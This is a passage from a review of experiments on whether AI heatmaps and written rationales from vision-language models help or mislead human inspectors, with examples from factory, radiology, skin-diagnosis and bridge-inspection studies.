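Heatmaps raised radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The groups with and without heatmaps both found 90.4 percent of lesions, but the balanced accuracies imply that false alarms fell from about 32 percent of the clear X-rays to 23 percent, or from 14 images per radiologist to 10. Because radiologists with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms without missing more lesions, they were better at telling X-rays with lesions from clear ones, not just more reluctant to report a lesion.

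Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent in the other group. The AI was again wrong on five images, with three false alarms and two misses. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. A rough test that treats every judgement as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, so chance could explain it. The experiment does rule out a gain as large as the one at Siemens.

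Whether these radiologists outperformed the AI depends on how much a missed lesion matters. With heatmaps, they averaged 10.5 errors on the 50 images, twice as many as the AI alone, but they missed an average of 0.7 lesions, while the AI missed two. Balanced accuracy gives the seven images with lesions as much weight as the 43 without, so the radiologists score higher on that measure, at 83.8 percent against the AI's 82.2.

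### Would they have done better with no AI at all?

Senoner and colleagues had preregistered a comparison with people working without AI, but they dropped it from the experiments with workers and radiologists to put more participants in the two main groups. They ran it only in an online repeat of the circuit-board task, with 430 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. There, balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent without AI, 81.4 percent with the AI's score and 87.6 percent with the score and heatmap, so the score added 9 points and the heatmap about 6 more.

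Online participants with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's mistakes (79.1 percent, compared with 65.8 percent in the score-only group). Still, all three groups did worse on average than the AI's 95.6 percent, which a participant could have matched by always following the score.

The factory workers are different, because they had worked for an average of almost 14 years and knew the boards. With just the reference picture, they might have scored above the 88.6 percent they reached with the AI's score alone. In that case the AI's score made them worse, perhaps by making them look for faults they couldn't find, and some of the heatmap's 7.7-point gain only made up for that loss. If they would have scored 80 percent unaided, both the AI's score and the heatmap helped. The experiment's results fit both possibilities equally well. For radiologists, nobody knows how many clear X-rays they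 would have called abnormal without a score beside the image. An agency deciding whether to buy inspection software would need to know how people perform without it, but an agency that already has the software and is deciding whether to turn on its heatmaps would not.

### Explaining the AI or pointing at the fault?

Senoner and colleagues made the Siemens heatmap by comparing each board with pictures of faultless ones, not with Grad-CAM. Their AI had learned only from such pictures, 50 for each of four board types, and it scored a new board by its similarity to them. The heatmap coloured each pixel by how far it differed from the same place on a good board, so a missing component appeared as a bright patch. Every board had a heatmap, whatever its score, so a worker could see a suspicious patch even on a board that the AI had wrongly passed.

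The heatmap shows workers which of the many components to check, which they can't learn from a single score. Senoner and colleagues say it carried no more information "from an AI perspective", because both groups saw the same score. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model's description of a similar circuit-board heatmap includes the caveat that such a map locates an anomaly without giving its cause or the type of defect. For the AI in Senoner and colleagues' study, though, locating an anomaly is hard to distinguish from explaining the score, since a spot that differs from a good board is more or less the AI's whole reason for a low score.

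Adding a third group that sees the score and a plain box around the most unusual spot could separate the two effects. If heatmaps help because they point at the fault, an agency should choose the method that locates damage best, whether or not it reflects how the AI reached its answer. If they help because people understand the AI better, a heatmap that marks the crack when the network relied on a stain beside it would mislead inspectors.

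Heatmaps don't always highlight the defect. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps for silicon wafers with the labelled defects on 594 samples for each of four models. The rank correlation between them was between 0.015 and 0.042 for three of the models and 0.318 for the fourth, where a value near 0 means the bright areas have no relation to the defects and 1 means the two match perfectly. A worker following a heatmap with a low value would look in the wrong place. The heatmap may still show accurately what the model used, since the model could have relied on something other than the defect.

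Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) point out in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* that research on visual cues gives reason to expect drawbacks from highlighting as well as benefits. Even an accurate highlight over one weld could draw an inspector's eye away from the next.

### From identical boards to weathered concrete

Faultless boards of one type all look the same, but two undamaged patches of a concrete bridge deck can differ in colour, texture, old repairs and water stains. An AI trained on one sound deck would probably highlight most of these differences on another. With no reference picture, an inspector would have to judge from experience whether a dark line was a crack or the mark of a formwork joint.

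The X-ray experiment resembles concrete inspection more closely than the circuit-board one does, and in it heatmaps did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues repeated only the circuit-board task with non-experts because healthy chests vary too much for a reference image to be useful. The X-ray heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which is also common in research on structural damage. Two other methods gave similar maps on the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. This makes it less likely that the result depended on the choice of Grad-CAM, but it doesn't show that any of the maps located the lesion.

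Heatmaps of this kind could still be worth having. Suppose inspectors responded as the radiologists did, following 82.1 percent of correct predictions with heatmaps and 72.4 percent without, and overruling 50.8 percent of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 57.7 percent without. Heatmaps would then reduce total errors whenever the AI was right more than about 42 percent of the time. But this calculation treats all errors as equal and assumes that people respond the same way however accurate the AI is. The models that Samsami and Nassar tested on bridge decks missed more than a third of cracked patches. If heatmaps made inspectors even slightly more willing to accept those misses, the harm might outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

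Some parts of a structure resemble the factory task more closely. A steel splice with forty identical bolts has an obvious normal appearance, so a missing nut would stand out much as a missing component does. Photographs from earlier inspections could also serve as references if the camera returned to the same position in similar light. Software could then highlight what had changed, and the inspector could check the highlight against the older picture. But the view of the boards was controlled, while a drone photograph taken from a new angle or after rain could differ from the last one almost everywhere. Defects were also common in both experiments, at 14 percent of images, and people judged the images sitting at a screen.

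### Four heatmap methods on cracked bridge decks

Samsami and Nassar posted their comparison of crack heatmaps in August 2026. Two of their three models, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small, are convolutional. The third, ViT-Tiny, is a *vision transformer*. It splits a photograph into patches and combines information from all of them at once, so its internal grids correspond less closely to places in the image.

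Three of their four heatmap methods combine feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, but weight them differently. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to places that respond strongly, which should help when a photograph shows several cracks. Eigen-CAM does not use the "crack" score and displays the dominant pattern in the feature maps. Score-CAM, a perturbation method, uses each feature map as a stencil over the photograph, runs the network on what remains visible, and weights the map by the resulting score.

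The fourth method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the model's score among the pixels. Each pixel gets its average contribution over every order in which the pixels could be added to the image. There are far too many orders to try, so Samsami and Nassar approximated the averages with gradients, and only for the convolutional models.

Their faithfulness test blurs a photograph in the heatmap's order of importance, restores a blurred copy in the same order, and plots the model's confidence in a crack during each process. The *faithfulness gap* is the area under the restoring curve minus the area under the blurring curve. For Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18, it was 0.820 − 0.240 = 0.580. A random ranking would score about zero, because blurring and restoring random parts produce the same kinds of picture in reverse order. The engineer's ratings in the table run from 1 (the heatmap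 does not capture the crack) to 3 (it captures the crack fully). The last column shows how often the heatmap's brightest point fell on a crack in a separate set of photographs with outlined cracks.

| Model | Method | Faithfulness gap | Engineer's rating | Brightest point on crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.580 | 2.71 | 53% |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.359 | 2.60 | 51% |
| | Score-CAM | 0.597 | 2.80 | 50% |
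| | SHAP | 0.490 | 1.25 | not given |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Grad-CAM++ | 0.417 | 2.78 | 67% |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.206 | 2.43 | 61% |
| | Score-CAM | 0.480 | 2.50 | 54% |
| | SHAP | 0.526 | 1.00 | not given |
| ViT-Tiny | Grad-CAM++ | −0.040 | 1.17 | 35% |
| | Eigen-CAM | −0.439 | 1.00 | 11% |
| | Score-CAM | −0.101 | 1.40 | 62% |

SHAP's heatmaps were among the more faithful on the convolutional models but the least plausible to the engineer, who gave at least 13 of the 15 the lowest possible rating. The evidence for their faithfulness is mixed. On ResNet-18, the model's confidence fell more slowly when the parts SHAP marked as important were removed than it did with any other method. Samsami and Nassar also note that tests of this kind favour some patterns of highlighting over others, which may have raised the scores for SHAP's scattered dots.

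The ratings are preliminary because one engineer gave them all and saw only four to nine heatmaps for each combination. They also reflect whether the heatmap covered the crack, so a heatmap that correctly showed that the model had relied on a water stain would earn a 1.

None of the heatmaps for the transformer was faithful by this test. Eigen-CAM's gap of −0.439 is much worse than a random ranking would give, so it mostly marked the parts that mattered least to the model's answer. Samsami and Nassar write that Score-CAM was the only method to remain informative on the transformer, but its gap was negative too, and further below zero than that of Grad-CAM++. What Score-CAM did do well was put its brightest point on a crack in 62 percent of cases, more often than any method managed on ResNet-18. An inspector could easily take such a heatmap as a sign that the model had based its answer on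 the crack, although the faithfulness test gives no support for this. (The two measurements come from different photographs, so they don't prove that any single heatmap was both well placed and unfaithful.)

Score-CAM was also much slower than Grad-CAM++, taking about 0.5 seconds per image on ResNet-18 compared with about 0.005 seconds. Half a second is fast enough for an engineer reviewing photographs in an office, but on live drone video the heatmap would lag behind the picture.

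### Crack outlines and inspectors' gaze

Heatmaps can also be used to outline cracks, rather than to explain a result to an inspector. Forest, Porta and colleagues (2023) did this for masonry walls in *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI*. Software normally learns to outline cracks from photographs in which someone has marked every cracked pixel, which is slow and expensive. Forest and colleagues instead trained a classifier on photographs labelled only as cracked or sound. For each photograph it classified as cracked, they extracted a heatmap, kept the pixels above a threshold, closed small gaps and removed specks. They used the resulting outlines to count the cracks and measure their area and greatest width.

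Forest and colleagues compared eight methods, most of which trace the model's score back to individual pixels. They left out Grad-CAM because its maps are too coarse for thin cracks, and perturbation methods because they take too much computing time. One of the eight, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph being inspected. Forest and colleagues used photographs of undamaged walls as the baseline, roughly equivalent to the faultless circuit board, and report that this improved the heatmaps.

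The outlines were less accurate than those from software trained on fully marked photographs, though Forest and colleagues found them good enough to monitor severity. The approach assumes that a pixel contributes to the "crack" score only if it belongs to a crack. If the classifier has learned to rely on stains that often accompany cracks, the outline will include the stains and the measured width will be too large. A heatmap that is slightly wider than the previous year's could also be mistaken for crack growth. Once the software reports a width, its recommendation is based on the heatmap, and an inspector who sees only the number cannot check how it was derived.

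*Inspector gaze-guided multitask learning for explainable structural damage assessment* (2025) describes XIDLE-Net, a network trained on damage labels and on maps of where inspectors looked in photographs. The network outputs both a damage level and a heatmap. It classified damage correctly 78.1 percent of the time, and its heatmaps scored 39.7 percent better than those that Grad-CAM produced from a standard network. If the heatmaps were scored against inspectors' gaze, that margin is unsurprising, because XIDLE-Net was trained on gaze data and the standard network was not.

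Such a heatmap is plausible by design, because it predicts where an inspector would look. But it may not be faithful, since the network can learn to imitate inspectors' gaze while basing the damage level on something else in the photograph. It could also repeat inspectors' habits by highlighting the places they would have checked anyway, which is unlikely to reveal the cracks they overlook.

The evaluations in these three crack and damage studies cover faithfulness scores, an engineer's ratings, outlines and gaze prediction, but not inspectors' decisions. XIDLE-Net would be a good candidate for testing those decisions, because its developers could show inspectors the same damage level with its gaze-trained heatmap, a Grad-CAM heatmap or no heatmap, and include photographs that the network had misjudged.

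## Do written rationales inform inspectors or only persuade them?

A heatmap shows an inspector where to look. A written rationale can also include the type of damage, a possible cause and the urgency of the repair. In experiments outside structural inspection, rationales have mostly made people more likely to follow a recommendation without clearly improving their decisions.

### From a photograph to a grade and a reason

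A *vision-language model* is software trained on images and text, so that it can answer questions about a photograph in sentences. The system in *Quantized Vision-Language Models for Damage Assessment* uses one to turn a photograph of a bridge into a repair priority, in four stages:

1. Software removes noise from the photograph, shrinks it and raises the contrast.
2. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, receives the photograph and an instruction to describe the type, severity, location and structural risk of the damage as a bridge inspection expert would.
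3. A second language model extracts the damage type, severity, location and risk from that description.
4. Fixed rules convert each of the four into a number from 0 to 1 and combine them: priority = 0.40 × severity + 0.35 × type + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × risk. The result falls into one of five levels of urgency.

In the second stage, an image encoder converts the photograph into numbers, and a small network translates these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then produces its description one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score s for every possible next token, based on the photograph, the instruction and the text so far. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

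pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*, which is 0.3 in this system. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to win. Suppose the next word will be either "moderate", with a score of 2.0, or "severe", with a score of 1.7. Dividing the difference by 0.3 gives 1, so "moderate" is e¹ or about 2.7 times as likely, and the probabilities are 73 and 27 percent. If an inspector ran the same photograph through the system four times, about one of the descriptions would call the damage severe. If the rules count "severe" as 1.0 and "moderate" as 0.5, that one word changes the priority by 0.20, which is a whole level of urgency if the five levels are equally wide. (The word scores and severity values are invented.)

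The rest of the description depends on which word the model draws. After "severe", it will tend to continue with phrases like "significant loss of section", whereas after "moderate" it will tend to describe the same photograph in milder terms. Either description may read well, but the inspector would not learn from either that the choice between the two grades was close.

Developers can ask the model to write its reasons before the grade, so that the reasons can influence the grade. But the grade can also depend on anything in the photograph, including a rust streak that the reasons don't mention.

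Other systems use separate models to decide and to explain. In the experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier diagnosed skin conditions, and a vision-language model then wrote a justification for each diagnosis. The second model had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could describe them accurately only by coincidence. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is similarly cautious about using a single model for both jobs, and describes its rationales as plausible narratives that fit its recommendations, not as insights into how it reached them.

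### Full marks for a stock description

*Quantized Vision-Language Models for Damage Assessment* compares three compressed versions of LLaVA, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, on 254 photographs of exposed reinforcing steel. Two civil engineering experts scored the descriptions out of 5, with up to 2 points for naming types of damage and 1 point each for stating severity, location and extent. The version the paper recommends averaged 3.18 points and took 5.67 seconds per photograph. The most compressed version was erratic, with 46 descriptions scoring 1 or less and 46 scoring 5.

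The scoring formulas give a point for stating a severity, whether or not it is correct. So the sentence "Severe, widespread cracking, corrosion and spalling with exposed rebar on the lower part of the beam" would earn 5 points for any photograph in the set, although the damage was minor in about a tenth of them. (*Spalling* is concrete breaking away from the surface.) The experts may have been stricter than the formulas. Still, a high score shows that a description covers the topics an inspection report should cover, not that an inspector could rely on it. Every photograph contained exposed steel, so the test couldn't measure how often the model describes damage on sound concrete.

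The bridge question-answering models that Varghese and colleagues tested have to cite photographs for their answers, so an inspector can at least look at those photographs. But both projects evaluate only what the models produce, so we have to turn to experiments on other kinds of decisions to find out whether such text helps the reader.

### Rejecting proposals for a stated reason

Lane and colleagues ran their experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social ventures through annual competitions. The 228 evaluators were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community volunteers. They screened 48 proposals from a 2024 global health competition, deciding whether each was good enough for the next round. They made some decisions without AI, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with both a recommendation and a written rationale.

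In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues analyse 3,002 decisions about early-stage innovations. Evaluators with AI made better decisions than those without it and were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written rationales made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not further improve their decisions. Some evidence suggested that the rationales also led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

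A newer version of the paper is less favourable to rationales. In the passages Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have passed and made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person rejects a wrong recommendation. The table compares the two accounts. Its agreement figures are less certain than the rest because they come from Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an agency's summary of the research.

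| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Decision quality, 2025 paper | baseline | better than no AI | better than no AI, but no better than recommendation only |
| Decision quality, newer version | baseline | better than no AI | no improvement |
| Correct overrides, newer version | does not apply | no figure given | fewer than with recommendation only |

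None of these accounts reports each group's accuracy or the number of correct overrides, so we cannot tell how much harm the rationales did. Rationales reportedly increased compliance, yet evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time with or without them. Both could be true if rationales made evaluators follow more of the AI's rejections but no more of its other recommendations, which would raise overall agreement only slightly.

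In the earlier paper, evaluators applied some objective criteria, which they could check against the facts in a proposal, and some subjective ones. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they also saw a rationale. When it recommended a pass, or a rejection on objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern among experts and non-experts.

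Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale. Studying the reasons may have exposed flaws in those reasons. But evaluators who already doubted a recommendation had more cause to click, so the clicks don't show that reading more closely leads to better overrides.

Screening proposals most resembles the office side of inspection, where an engineer sorts a long list of reported defects by urgency. Both tasks involve many cases, with little time for each and no physical test that can settle the answer. Like a rejected proposal, a crack marked "no action" gets no second look, at least until the next inspection. If engineers react as the evaluators did, rationales could be most dangerous when they support closing a case.

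The effect might also be reversed in bridge inspection. Okoone reports that the researchers link it to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. In an inspection, the bad news is damage, so rationales could make engineers accept more false alarms, which are usually less serious than misses. The experiment is also weaker evidence about work on site, because an inspector who doubts a rationale can re-examine the concrete, while the evaluators could only reread the application.

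### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

Xu and colleagues tested rationales on photographs, which is closer to what an inspector does. In their first study, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin marks were melanoma or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence score. Others also saw a heatmap, photographs of similar cases with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by the vision-language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they had AI compared with when they didn't.

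| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People shown rationales gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. They lost significantly more than people shown only the diagnosis (p = 0.035), though each person saw only two wrong diagnoses. The four groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

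Compared with the diagnosis alone, adding the rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way to any AI, rationales would reduce total errors whenever the AI was right more than 58 percent of the time. Most inspection software that an agency would consider buying should meet that threshold. But if the AI's errors were mostly missed cracks, and each error the rationale caused did 20 times as much harm as one it prevented, the AI would have to be right more than 96 percent of the time for rationales to reduce total harm.

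The quality of the rationales made little difference. Three dermatologists rated them for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people did better with rationales than with heatmaps or similar cases, and this advantage was more noticeable for rationales the dermatologists had rated poorly. A poor rationale shouldn't help much if people are weighing its content. Many people were probably reassured just by seeing a fluent reason.

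Xu and colleagues found that the misleading rationales often cited features that were unclear or only partly present. They were rarely outright fabrications. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and its rationale pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Many harmless moles are slightly uneven, just as many harmless cracks are slightly irregular, so an accurate observation can still be poor evidence for the conclusion.

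The second study gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph from a wide range of possibilities. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time. The AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the diagnosis with a rationale raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the diagnosis alone. This is true on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with a rationale to 4.4 points better.

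Wrong diagnoses from the AI had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But their accuracy on these cases had little room to fall. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong diagnoses. If they would have been right on about 11.5 percent of those cases on their own, each had an average of only 0.3 correct answers to lose. Accuracy also would not have changed when a physician replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer.

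A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But even the physicians' accuracy depended more on the AI being right when they saw its output before making their own diagnosis. When the output included rationales, seeing it first increased the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 percentage points, the largest for any type of explanation.

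Rationales also had opposite effects on how well the two groups' confidence matched their accuracy. For lay people, rationales made the match worse when the AI was wrong. Among physicians with rationales, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI. A similar improvement could help in an inspection, because an inspector who knows which judgements are shaky can ask for a second opinion or a test. However, the comparison group had no AI, so some of the physicians' improvement may have come from the AI's diagnosis and not the rationale.

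Judging a mole is similar to judging a crack. Most are harmless, a few are dangerous, and people tell them apart by visible features such as an irregular border or a change in width. A laboratory test can settle doubt about a mole, as a core sample can for some kinds of concrete damage. But half of the marks the lay participants saw were melanomas, far more than in ordinary life, and nobody could examine the patient. A certified inspector also knows cracks much better than these physicians knew the diseases in the photographs.

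Dermatologists may be a closer match to inspectors than lay people are, and explanations helped them a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9 percent with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7 percent with an explanation as well (p = 0.013). Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If the phase with explanations always came second, practice could account for some of the gain. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that inspectors would respond to a rationale as lay people do.

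### Reading the reason instead of checking the evidence

Several experiments from 2026 are consistent with the view that written rationales persuade people without informing them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's predictions alone with the same predictions plus narratives of varying persuasiveness. The narratives made people rely on the AI somewhat more but did not substantially change their accuracy. The paper also reports some early evidence that the most persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

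*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses *false trust* to measure persuasion. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. In the invented weld experiment, it would be 12 percent without explanations (10 wrong out of 82 accepted recommendations) and 17 percent with them (16 out of 94). The paper's own experiment found that explanations written after the answer persuaded people to judge more answers correct, and that one type led to very high false trust.

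One reason may be that people read the rationale instead of looking at the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's recommendations for a shift plan. With explanations on the screen, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having explanations, but did not accept significantly more recommendations or feel significantly more confident. A shift plan and its explanation fit on one screen, but on a bridge the rationale is on a tablet and the evidence is on a beam that may be overhead. It would be even easier there to read the rationale without examining the beam.

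### "Shrinkage, non-structural"

Suppose software finds a crack on the side of a concrete beam, recommends no action and displays this rationale: "Vertical crack, about 0.2 mm wide, with no rust staining. Consistent with drying shrinkage. Non-structural." Concrete shrinks as it dries and can crack if something holds it in place. Such cracks are often harmless, but a crack caused by load may mean the beam is overstressed. The rationale makes five claims, and an inspector standing at the beam can check only some of them.

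| Claim | What the inspector can do on site |
|---|---|
| About 0.2 mm wide | Hold a crack-width card, printed with lines of known width, against several points |
| Vertical | Follow the crack to both ends, since one that turns diagonal near a support may come from shear |
| No rust staining | Look along the crack and under the beam with a flashlight |
| Consistent with drying shrinkage | Nothing decisive, though older photographs may show when the crack appeared |
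| Non-structural | Nothing by eye alone, because this depends on the loads, the reinforcement and whether the crack moves |

The first three claims describe the concrete, and the last two interpret it. "Consistent with" is especially ambiguous, because a crack can be equally consistent with shrinkage and something worse. For example, bending can also produce narrow vertical cracks near the middle of a beam.

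The software may have had no way to measure the crack width it reported. The system in *Quantized Vision-Language Models for Damage Assessment* worked from photographs reduced to 640 by 480 pixels. If such a photograph shows a metre of beam, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres, eight times the width of this crack. A language model can still produce "0.2 mm" because figures like that are common in descriptions of shrinkage cracks. An inspector who measures 0.6 millimetres learns that the crack is wider than reported and that the software's stated widths can be wrong.

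If the first three claims turn out to be true, the inspector still has to decide how much they support the last two. Suppose that of 100 cracks the software describes this way, 80 come from shrinkage and 20 from load. Suppose also that 90 percent of the shrinkage cracks and 60 percent of the load cracks really are narrow, and that 95 and 80 percent respectively have no rust. Assume that vertical cracks are equally common in both groups, so the direction doesn't help to tell them apart. If width and rust are independent, the number of cracks that pass both checks is:

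- shrinkage: 80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68.4
- load: 20 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 9.6

Of the 78 cracks that pass, 9.6 (about 12 percent) still come from load. Checking the rationale has lowered the risk from 20 percent, but an inspector who takes three confirmed observations as proof of "non-structural" will misjudge about one in eight of these cracks.

The inspector would learn more by watching the crack while a truck crosses. If 95 percent of shrinkage cracks and 30 percent of load cracks show no measurable movement, then the share caused by load falls to about 4 percent among cracks that also show no movement. The rationale doesn't mention movement, and a single photograph couldn't have shown it.

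The causal notes in Morrison and colleagues' study may have helped some people by letting them see where the argument failed. "Consistent with drying shrinkage" does not give an inspector an argument to check. A more useful rationale would state what the conclusion depends on, such as "Shrinkage is likely if the crack is old and does not open under traffic." The inspector could then check both conditions to test the conclusion, even if the software had reached it for another reason.

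## When do explanations help, and when do they mislead?

The experiments described so far had mixed results. Heatmaps made factory workers much more accurate, while written rationales led lay people to accept more wrong skin diagnoses. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) statistically pooled the results of 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI), a method called *meta-analysis*. In all of them, people chose between fixed answers, and researchers scored each choice as right or wrong.

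Haag compared people who had AI recommendations with explanations first with people who had no help (4,589 participants), and then with people who had the recommendations alone (7,706 participants). Only the second comparison isolates the explanation. To combine results from different tasks, Haag expressed each one as *Hedges' g*:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, s is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. If inspectors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean a gain of about 5 points.

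| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – all except the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
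| – explanations that mark or weight features, such as heatmaps | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – explanations by example | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the recommendation. With the same spread of 10 points, adding an explanation would raise accuracy by 0.9 points. A randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. A trial comparing separate groups would need about 1,900 inspectors per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small.

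Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how well it documented the random assignment of participants and whether it excluded people afterwards. The four high-risk studies reported the largest gains, and without them the average is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). For the middle group, the paper reports an interval that includes zero but a p-value of 0.02, which is inconsistent. The high-risk studies may also have used different tasks from the rest, so the pattern doesn't prove that poor methods inflated the results.

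The kind of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task, an idea called *cognitive fit*. A heatmap can show where a crack is, but it's a poor way to explain why the bridge should close. The categories of explanation don't include written rationales, so the result is weak evidence about text from language models.

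Haag's analysis gives only limited support to its conclusion that the effect of explanations depends heavily on circumstances. After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the rest varied around an average of 0.10 by little more than chance would produce. But the analysis measured only overall accuracy, so it could have missed large effects of circumstances on overreliance and underreliance. Haag also couldn't test several conditions likely to matter, such as the AI's accuracy and the validity of its explanations, because most studies didn't report them or differed too little on them. Evidence about these conditions has to come from single experiments.

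### Is the reason quicker to check than the work is to redo?

An explanation is of little use to an inspector if checking it takes as long as making the original judgement. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the AI's advice easier to verify.

We can express the trade-off as a simple inequality. Checking a recommendation is worth the time if

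p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose software grades the corrosion on a beam, and one grade in 20 is wrong. A check catches 80 percent of wrong grades, and each wrong grade that gets through causes an hour of extra work later. The expected saving from a check is 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If the software shows only the grade, the inspector has to estimate the rusted share of the whole surface again, which takes five minutes and isn't worth it. If the software also outlines the rust, the inspector can see in half a minute whether the outline is right. The explanation has turned a check that wasn't worth making into one that is. (All the numbers are invented.)

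The same inequality shows how an explanation can mislead. If a fluent rationale convinces the inspector that only one grade in 100 is wrong, the expected saving falls to 0.48 minutes, and even the half-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. The inspector then stops checking, although the software is as unreliable as before.

A quick check also has to test the right thing. An inspector can confirm in a second that a heatmap covers a dark line, but that doesn't show whether the line is a crack, a scratch or the mark of a formwork joint. Checking the claim that a crack is "non-structural" takes much longer, because it means repeating the engineer's analysis. The Siemens heatmaps may have worked well because a worker could quickly and reliably check the marked spot against the picture of a good board.

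When a miss could bring down a span, L is so large that every weld is worth checking, whatever the cost, whether the AI flagged it or cleared it. An explanation can still help by raising d, for instance by showing the inspector which edge of the weld to clean and examine.

### Does the AI seem competent, and whose decision is it?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated why an explanation might stop people from checking an AI's answer. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. Of these participants, 102 also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer, calculated with SHAP. The AI was 98 percent accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong on half the cars.

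Afterwards, participants rated how clearly the AI had shown its reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these ratings and to the number of times each person had given up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. With ratings of competence and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer gave up fewer right answers (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were associated with giving up more right answers (indirect effects of +0.211 and +0.217). Together, these indirect effects outweighed the direct one, so people who found the reasoning clearer tended to give up more right answers overall (a net effect of +0.173).

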